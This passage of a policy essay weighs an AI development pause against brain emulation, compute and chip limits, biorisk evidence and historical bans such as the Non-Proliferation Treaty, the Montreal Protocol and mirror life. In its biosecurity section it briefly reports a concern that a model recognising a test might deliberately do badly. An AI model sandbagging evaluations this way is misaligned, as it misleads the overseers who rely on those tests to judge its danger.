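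Recording a living brain may be harder than mapping a dead one, because recording has to capture millions of cells at once without killing the animal, while microscopes can spend years imaging a preserved brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn in small animals how wiring determines activity and apply what they learn to larger brains, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this.

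Models of the whole fly brain already predict how some of its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An animated fly that walks and cleans itself may not meet that standard. If programmers trained a separate controller to move its legs, realistic walking would reveal little about the brain model. Most models also leave out the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. When the team scored existing models of various animals on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them.

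Human brain emulation therefore seems very unlikely within the next 10 or 15 years unless progress speeds up enormously. The team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The field could grow quickly if governments or investors blocked from building AI turned to it instead, and a halt to AI development lasting several decades would give it time to succeed.

### Would compute limits catch an emulation?

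A treaty might restrict brain emulation through its definition of AI, its limits on training or its control of chips. The MIRI draft's broad definition would probably cover an emulation, but its limits on training are less suited to emulations, because most of an emulation's abilities would come from the scanned brain. Developers might still do something much like training when they fit the model's unknown values to recordings of brain activity, but nobody knows how much compute this would take.

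It is also unclear whether running an emulation would count as training. An ordinary language model does not change its parameters as it runs, but a brain changes its connections whenever it learns, so a faithful emulation would train continuously. If each human neuron needed as much computation as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse neuron, a human emulation at normal speed would pass the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after between five weeks and 15 months. The limit would not apply if the treaty classed this as running a finished model, an ambiguity the drafters could remove by adding a sentence.

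Chip controls would be more effective against emulation, at least of human brains. A mouse emulation needs only about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single modern chip can supply, but it also needs one to two terabytes of memory. The draft would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes, enough for roughly one mouse emulation. At the same memory per neuron, emulating a human brain would take between 16,000 and 32,000 H100s, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a cluster that large.

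This protection would weaken if engineers found ways to store a brain in less memory, or built specialised computers that a treaty on AI chips did not cover. The draft's compute rules would not stop anyone from scanning brains, so a country could collect wiring diagrams while the treaty was in force and run them as soon as the limits lapsed. Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide, since the raw images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. An agreement meant to last for decades could require governments to declare such projects.

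Brain mapping could also undermine compute limits long before anyone emulates a person. Some researchers hope it will lead to AI systems built more like human brains. If a detailed study of the mouse brain revealed how it learns so much from so little experience, programmers might apply the same principle in AI without emulating a brain. That could produce the kind of low-compute method that Steve Byrnes worries about.

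## Does delaying AI leave people more exposed to engineered pandemics and other dangers?

A halt lasting decades would give genetic enhancement or brain emulation time to mature, but during that time people would remain exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and new dangers created by science. A safe superintelligence might reduce these dangers, for instance by designing vaccines faster or helping governments avoid wars, so even a successful halt could allow a catastrophe that AI would have prevented.

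### Two kinds of risk

Some risks build up for as long as a condition lasts. If nuclear arsenals brought a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, the chance would reach almost 10 per cent over a century. Other risks come with a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and depend on how well people have prepared for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the first kind state risk and the second transition risk.

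Every year of delay adds state risk, but delay lowers transition risk if people use the time to make AI safer. AI can bring both kinds. Building superintelligence carries transition risk because it is a single step, while existing systems add state risk because somebody could misuse them in any year they remain available.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability *p* if someone built it today, and safety work reduces this risk at a rate *k* a year. Other dangers add a risk of *m* every year until a safe superintelligence ends them. If both risks are fairly small, the total risk from waiting *t* years is roughly

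$$mt + p\,e^{-kt}$$

Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile as long as AI risk is falling faster than the other risks are adding up. The two rates are equal when

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kp}{m}$$

If *kp* is smaller than *m*, any delay makes things worse.

With the invented figures *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, if other dangers add 0.2 per cent a year, the best delay is about 23 years and cuts the total risk from 20 per cent to about 7. If they add 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 7 years and the total risk is still about 17 per cent, so even a perfectly timed delay achieves little when other dangers are this high.

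The table shows how the 23-year result changes when one input changes.

| Input | Starting value | Best delay if halved | Best delay if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk today, *p* | 0.2 | 16 years | 30 years |
| Other dangers, *m* | 0.002 a year | 30 years | 16 years |
| Rate of safety progress, *k* | 0.1 a year | 32 years | 15 years |

The rate of safety progress, *k*, matters slightly more than any other factor, but its effect reverses at low values. If *k* were 0.01, the best delay would be zero, because AI would become safer too slowly to justify waiting. An agreement that stopped safety research along with everything else would therefore bring the harms of delay with almost none of the benefits.

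In practice, *m* may be the bigger source of uncertainty, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk from engineered pandemics. If that risk were ten times the 0.2 per cent in the example, the best delay would fall from 23 years to none. Only the risk that superintelligence would remove counts towards *m*. If a safe superintelligence could prevent only half of all pandemics, the risk from the other half would not be a reason to shorten the delay.

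### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but in his latest work he is surprisingly impatient for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation. The main danger to people alive today is ordinary disease and ageing, and about 170,000 people die each day from all causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

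Bostrom assumes that an average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase expected lifespan as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent. That threshold depends on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom does not argue that anyone should accept such odds, according to the online exchange *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is “acceptable”*.

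His fuller model allows people to wait. It has the same falling AI risk as the earlier example, but the yearly danger is now an individual's chance of dying of anything, which is $m_0$ = 1/40 before a successful launch and $m_1$ = 1/1400 after it. The expected years of remaining life from a launch at time *t* are

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p\,e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

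$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}$$

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, this gives a delay of about three and a half months, compared with 23 years in the earlier example. The delay is shorter because an average person's chance of dying each year is 2.5 per cent, more than ten times the 0.2 per cent for catastrophes alone. If the initial AI risk were 50 per cent, the best delay would be about nine and a half years. But if safety improved by only 1 per cent a year, the formula would give no delay, even with an initial risk of 50 per cent.

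Bostrom then changes some of the assumptions. Valuing distant years less favors a longer wait, because the centuries people stand to gain count for less. Expecting a better life after the launch favors a shorter wait, as does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor. These changes rarely lead to very long delays.

More importantly, Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI is developed, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work instead of guessing what it will be like. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and much slower gains after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests during the pause would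 allow an early launch if the system kept passing and a longer wait if it kept failing.

MIRI's draft treaty would do almost the opposite of what Bostrom advises, by stopping general-purpose AI well before it neared superintelligence. Plan A is closer to his advice, since its long pause comes just before superintelligence, but AI would reach that point more slowly than he recommends.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause could push AI work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause, making a sudden restart more dangerous than steady progress. A tightly enforced global ban might become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that such leads are now only a few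 months.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects most strongly to Bostrom's counting only people who are already alive, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left this issue for future work, but Häggström thinks the caveat lets him disown a reckless conclusion that policymakers may take literally.

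In Bostrom's formula, with *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, a ten-year delay would reduce the expected years of life of people alive today by about 9 per cent and cut the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations would probably accept that trade-off. The case for a short delay therefore depends on ignoring future people almost completely.

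Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what living people want. He expects most would reject even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it seems plausible. Bostrom suggests that an old person's wish to protect a grandchild may roughly cancel a young person's wish to save a grandparent. That argument covers only concern for people who are alive, and many people also care whether humanity continues.

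Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Someone who favors building it quickly could reply that people with terminal illnesses haven't consented to a long ban either. But a ban would leave those patients in the danger they already face, while a failed launch would kill billions of people who didn't want it built.

Other readers of the paper objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would matter, and writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume that it doesn't happen. If medicine doubled the average remaining lifespan to 80 years, the best wait under his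 formula would be six and a half years in the example, instead of three and a half months. Even a moderate chance of this is a reason to wait longer and for any agreement on AI to allow medical research.

In the basic model, a recommended delay of three years today becomes two years after one year has passed, because safety work lowers the AI risk in the meantime. A reader in the online exchange was therefore wrong to argue that the recommended delay would be another three years once the first three had passed, and so on forever. Bostrom does see a political version of this problem, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, they may keep postponing the launch.

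### Does AI make a biological attack easier?

These calculations treat the danger from everything else as fixed, but limits on AI could change it. AI might help someone start a pandemic, and it might also help others prevent or contain one.

Biological attacks have been extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the few people who want to carry one out rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. People fear that AI will supply the expertise. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a written test of practical virology on which leading experts scored 22 per cent on average. Novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

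A laboratory trial gave a much more reassuring result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled parts of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

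The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. An analysis done afterwards, which pooled all the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out that AI made success slightly less likely.

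The trial also tested models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the trial had counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials. Only 29 of them had followed a plan that could have worked; the others had not, often because a model had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Better advice might not have brought everyone else up to that rate, since the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger benefit.

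*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments should not rely on inexperience for protection, since the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports the opposite view, because more than nine in ten novices failed even though they were given a well-equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set it up themselves. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined group could keep trying for years.

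OpenAI treats its newest models as dangerous enough to need special precautions. On 30 October it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model that is meant for biologists and refuses fewer sensitive questions. In the accompanying safety report, called a system card, OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below the maximum. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model exceeded the company's indicative thresholds for that level on three of four tests, and only approved organisations may use it. OpenAI also warns in the system card that the tests don't measure the model's full capacity to cause harm.

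GPT-6.2, OpenAI's general model from November, has the same biological rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model's scores fell slightly on tests for the High level and rose slightly on tests for the maximum level. He doubts that it has reached the maximum, but he isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes early versions of harder tests that OpenAI is trying, in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and carries out simulated laboratory work.

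These ratings are a company's judgements about its own models, and nobody seems to have published a trial of novices using 2026 models in a real laboratory. AI has probably made a biological attack somewhat easier, and the newest models probably help more than those in the earlier trial did, but the size of the effect is unknown.

An agreement that froze general-purpose AI would stop this danger from growing, but it would not remove the help that current models already give. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) points out that the risk also depends on who is using a model, what they can do in a laboratory and which materials they can get. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside AI policy, such as from companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

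### Biological models that compute limits could miss

Some of the most powerful AI tools in biology are biological design models, which learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text and suggest new sequences. In work that first appeared in 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people, and similar ones might one day treat bacterial disease. But the result shows that AI can now help design a whole working virus.

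It didn't require a frontier model. Evo 1 reportedly has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. That took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, by the standard rule of six operations per parameter for each letter. The MIRI draft would require approval for a run of this size, but its prohibition would start at runs about 80 times larger. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish the run in a little over nine days, so someone who ignored the approval rule might escape notice.

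But the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of training data, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is above the draft's upper limit. A treaty as strict as MIRI's could therefore stop the biggest biological models, unless its exceptions for narrow uses covered them. A looser treaty would still allow them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the general-purpose models that need the most scrutiny, and both versions of Evo fall well below that.

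A single compute threshold works poorly for biology, because a small model trained on the right data can be more worrying than a much larger one trained on ordinary text. Lowering the threshold for all models would burden a lot of harmless research. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on genetic data would be more precise. Governments could also control the most sensitive data and who may use the finished tools.

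Limits on general-purpose AI would still help keep such controls effective. Some developers withhold details of their biological tools to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a British government evaluation of whether general AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this as their general abilities improve, which would make withholding details less effective.

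General models are also becoming able to do specialised biological work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of its computer tests of protein design, although they are still clearly worse at predicting complete protein structures. If this continues, limits on frontier AI would cover more of the biological danger, but they would also hold back more of the benefit, since protein design is central to developing new drugs.

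### What would defenders lose?

AI could help to detect an outbreak, trace its origin and develop treatments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a start-up's model for identifying engineered pathogens. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Government bodies can use GPT-Rosalind-6 for approved biodefence work. It scored 49.6 per cent on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, up from 28.9 per cent for the previous version. A freeze would prevent further improvements of this kind.

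Defenders would keep their existing tools if AI were delayed, and many of them have barely begun to use those tools. Some of the most useful protections, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and checks on DNA orders, need no frontier AI. However quickly AI designs a new vaccine, it still has to pass clinical trials and be manufactured, while an attacker doesn't have to wait for a trial. More capable AI might therefore help attackers sooner than it helps defenders, even if defenders eventually gain more.

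Restricting access can shift this balance. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post about when companies should release their models, suggests that attackers probably have a bigger natural advantage in biology than in computer security, but that models can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. It also considers giving defenders stronger models than the public for as long as possible, which would take a lot of discipline and cost companies a lot of revenue. If the public later got a much more capable model all at once, society might be less prepared than if it had adapted gradually.

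An agreement could let approved laboratories develop AI for vaccines and disease detection under inspection while freezing general-purpose models. The exemption would need careful limits because a government could use it to hide other work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has no inspectors who might notice.

### Stopping early or stopping late

Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI arrives, they are more likely to rise than to fall, because new weapons could spread faster than new medicines. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause after AGI short, but it is also a reason to stop earlier, before systems that dangerous exist. Stopping earlier would, however, give up the rapid safety progress he expects once researchers can study an actual AGI system.

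The earlier example can weigh these two effects against each other. After the best possible delay, the total risk is

$$\frac{m}{k}\left(1+\ln\frac{kp}{m}\right)$$

For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio of *m* to *k*. Suppose other dangers add 0.4 per cent a year to the risk during an early pause at today's level of AI, but 1 per cent a year during a late pause just short of full deployment. The late pause is then better only if safety research goes more than two and a half times as fast as it would during the early pause. Research might go much faster than that with a real AGI to study, at least for the first year.

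However, this comparison leaves out the danger of getting to AGI and assumes that everyone would stop once they got there. By then each competitor would need only a little more time to win, and if one cheated, the others would have very little time to respond.

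## Can powerful technologies other than AI be held back?

Many people expect limits on AI to fail because they think humanity eventually builds every useful technology that is possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated this belief precisely as the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

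Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as other science advances. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, researchers may reach it through other work, or better instruments may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try. It could also be false if people carry on with science but never develop some technology within their reach, which is what a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to achieve.

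The conjecture contains no dates. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws governing them. He also notes that people may never use a capability they have. The conjecture is therefore an argument against prevention, but it is compatible with an agreement to delay, reorder or reshape the transition.

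If somebody has a 5 per cent chance each year of building a forbidden technology, it will probably exist within 14 years. If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 1 per cent, it will probably exist within 69 years. Somebody would still build it eventually, but about two generations later. To make it likely that nobody ever builds it, the yearly chance has to keep falling. If it started at 1 per cent and fell gradually, halving every decade, the chance of anyone ever building the technology would be about 14 per cent. If Bostrom's argument is right, the yearly chance would normally rise instead, because general progress makes the forbidden technology easier to build.

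### Competition and momentum

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Many historians reject it, because when they study an invention closely they find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks that choice matters in individual cases but that competition explains much of the long-run pattern. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that technology creates options and "military–economic competition" forces people to take them. He argued that a group can ignore a new technology only until a rival gains an advantage from it, and must then adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

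Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers largely gave up firearms in the 17th century. By his account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how completely guns disappeared. The policy lasted about 200 years, partly because the sea made Japan hard to invade. American steamships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades competition had pushed Japan to industrialise. Dafoe's theory is thus better at explaining which technologies are hard to refuse than at predicting how long a refusal can last. It also implies that a technology is easier to refuse if it offers little military or economic advantage.

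Dafoe thinks that each breakthrough has a window of time in which it is likely to happen. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody is likely to make the discovery. If Dafoe is right, keeping large-scale computing power scarce could move the window, but asking one laboratory to hold back would hardly affect it.

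The historian Thomas Hughes argued that people can steer a technology fairly freely while it is young, but that changing course becomes expensive as it acquires factories, trained workers, investors and customers. He called this technological momentum. *Momentum*, an essay in technology studies, notes that Western governments usually regulated large technical systems only after their initial growth. Acting late can still work, though, because momentum can run out. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, describes later phases in which people rebuild mature systems, fight over them or let them decline.

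### Nuclear and biological weapons

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology.

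Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material from declared sites. They can do this because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive plants can make. The checks failed in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. Many governments then gave inspectors wider rights. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

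The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons are still the strongest evidence against the view that competition always wins, because few technologies offer a greater military advantage, and dozens of countries that could probably have built a bomb have chosen not to. An alliance with a nuclear-armed country was often enough. But the treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, so it could only limit the spread of a weapon that already existed.

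The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons for every member but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

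Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had believed the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no way to prove this. In 2001 the American government rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would miss violations while exposing defence and commercial secrets. Most countries seem to have complied with the convention anyway, perhaps because biological weapons are unreliable and can infect the side that uses them.

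### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest success came after the technology had been in use for decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already common in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production in steps, and they later tightened the schedule to a complete phase-out. Members report what they make and trade, and they restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. Every country has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals.

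Scientists have also caught a serious breach. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries declared almost no production. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't need access to factories there because the gas drifted across the border. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, though a large one uses a lot of electricity.

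Substitutes for CFCs made the agreement much easier. People wanted cold refrigerators and didn't care which gas was inside them. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support a phase-out and could sell the replacements. An AI company asked to stop at today's level of capability has no comparable substitute to sell, except perhaps narrower systems for particular jobs.

### Cloned and edited children

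After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments moved quickly to ban human cloning. Efforts to agree a binding worldwide treaty failed because governments couldn't agree whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the United Nations instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, and nobody inspects laboratories for cloned human embryos, but no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

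The absence of human cloning is weaker evidence that bans work than it seems. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a child there. The procedure often fails, endangers the child and meets a need that hardly anyone has. Lack of demand may explain this absence as well as bans do.

Editing the genes of an embryo is a better test, because more people might want it. The resulting child can pass the change on to their own children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, but none stopped him, and his work became public only when a journalist found records of the trial. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally,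 and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. The United States blocks it indirectly, through a rule that stops the drug regulator from considering applications for such trials. Congress has renewed that rule since 2015. No international treaty covers every country, so a determined clinic can go abroad. In 2016 an American doctor went to Mexico to use a different technique forbidden in the United States, which combines DNA from three people.

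In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Within months, new American companies were raising money to pursue it. Preventive announced about $30 million to study whether embryos could be edited safely, and Manhattan Genomics said it aimed to prevent disease. Existing rules have probably delayed births of edited children, because doctors who break them risk their careers. But so far the technique has been unsafe and few parents have asked for it. The rules would be much harder to maintain if a safe method existed, particularly if one country decided to allow it.

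These rules also leave a large gap, because a ban on editing doesn't cover choosing among embryos with unaltered DNA, the form of reprogenetics that companies already sell. Some European countries restrict embryo selection too, but much of it is legal in the United States. Stopping genetic enhancement in general would therefore require a new rule based on a procedure's purpose, and a clinic can easily describe a test for intelligence as a test for something else.

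### Stopping mirror life before it exists

Mirror life is a technology that scientists are trying to stop before anyone can build it. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would have every such molecule reversed.

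In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a mirror organism, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Several of them had previously hoped to build one, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by researchers at the National University of Singapore. They mainly fear that a mirror bacterium could escape. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not either. Most existing antibiotics would probably fail against it.

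Nobody can confirm these predictions without making the bacterium. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. But scientists have found it unusually easy to agree, because a bacterium with hardly any use isn't worth even a modest chance of such a disaster.

No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports estimates that success would take another 10 to 30 years. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) notes that scientists who expect the technology to become possible are among those pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.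 In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In July RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life.

The firmest rule so far is a US policy dated 20 July 2026, which forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions must check all their life-science research against the policy, and offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

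The policy replaces a system based mainly on lists of dangerous organisms with a broader judgement of risk. People who work on AI are divided over the same choice between fixed lines and flexible grades. A list of known germs would have missed mirror bacteria, because none exist. But judgement makes rules harder to predict, and even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Work done entirely on a computer generally remains allowed, as Wain-Hobson notes, and a company that takes no federal money can avoid most of the restrictions. No binding international ban exists.

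Scientists also disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror life. Mirror-image molecules make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, an assembly of non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Neither line of research is meant to produce mirror life, but Ireland reports that some experts worry about combining their results. This is the indirect route Bostrom had in mind, in which useful research makes a forbidden goal easier to reach. The Singapore researchers suggest increasing scrutiny as projects get closer to creating an organism that can reproduce.

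A ban on mirror life has a good chance of lasting, because no company would lose a market and mirror life would not give any army a weapon it could safely use. Restraint so far is weak evidence that a ban would last, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2024 or 2025 anyway. AI may shorten the time before someone can. Dario Amodei argued in January that a model more capable than any of today's could greatly speed up the creation of mirror life. A limit on frontier AI might therefore help a limit on mirror life to hold.

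### Rules for neurotechnology

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which includes brain implants and wearable devices that record brain activity. It recommends that governments protect freedom of thought and the privacy of brain data, require informed consent and guard against employers using such devices to monitor workers. It also advises against non-medical use on children. Governments don't have to follow the recommendation, and UNESCO has no inspectors to check whether they do.

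UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology wouldn't stop a company from building an implant that made healthy adults more intelligent, because it concerns how people use the technology, much as the American and Chinese statement on military AI concerns how armies use AI. Medical regulators have more power over implants, since they can refuse a trial or keep a device off the market. But they judge devices on safety and effectiveness for patients, so a safe implant that greatly enhanced its users might pass. UNESCO acted while the devices were still rare, and if countries write its advice into law now, fewer companies and customers will lose from the rules than if they wait.

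### How the technologies compare

The table compares frontier AI with reprogenetics, brain implants and gene synthesis, which is the manufacture of DNA to order.

| | Frontier AI | Reprogenetics | Gene synthesis | Brain implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars for a leading developer; far less to copy older models | Tens of thousands of dollars a family for IVF and selection; unknown for stronger methods | Low; laboratories can order short genes cheaply | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and test a device |
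| Scarce inputs | Advanced chips from very few makers | Eggs, and large genetic databases | Few; many firms sell DNA, and some sell machines that make it | Specialised electrodes, surgeons and trial volunteers |
| Visibility | High for large data centres; low for small clusters and research | Low; the work resembles ordinary IVF | Low; dangerous orders can resemble harmless ones | High for surgery and trials; lower for wearable devices |
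| Demand | Very strong from companies, consumers and armies | Modest now; could grow if gains became large and reliable | Strong, nearly all for legitimate research and medicine | Strong among some patients; little among healthy people |
| Existing rules | No agreed limit on capability; American controls on chip exports | Many bans on heritable editing; selection often legal | Treaty ban on weapons; patchy and often voluntary checks on orders | Medical regulation; non-binding UNESCO advice |

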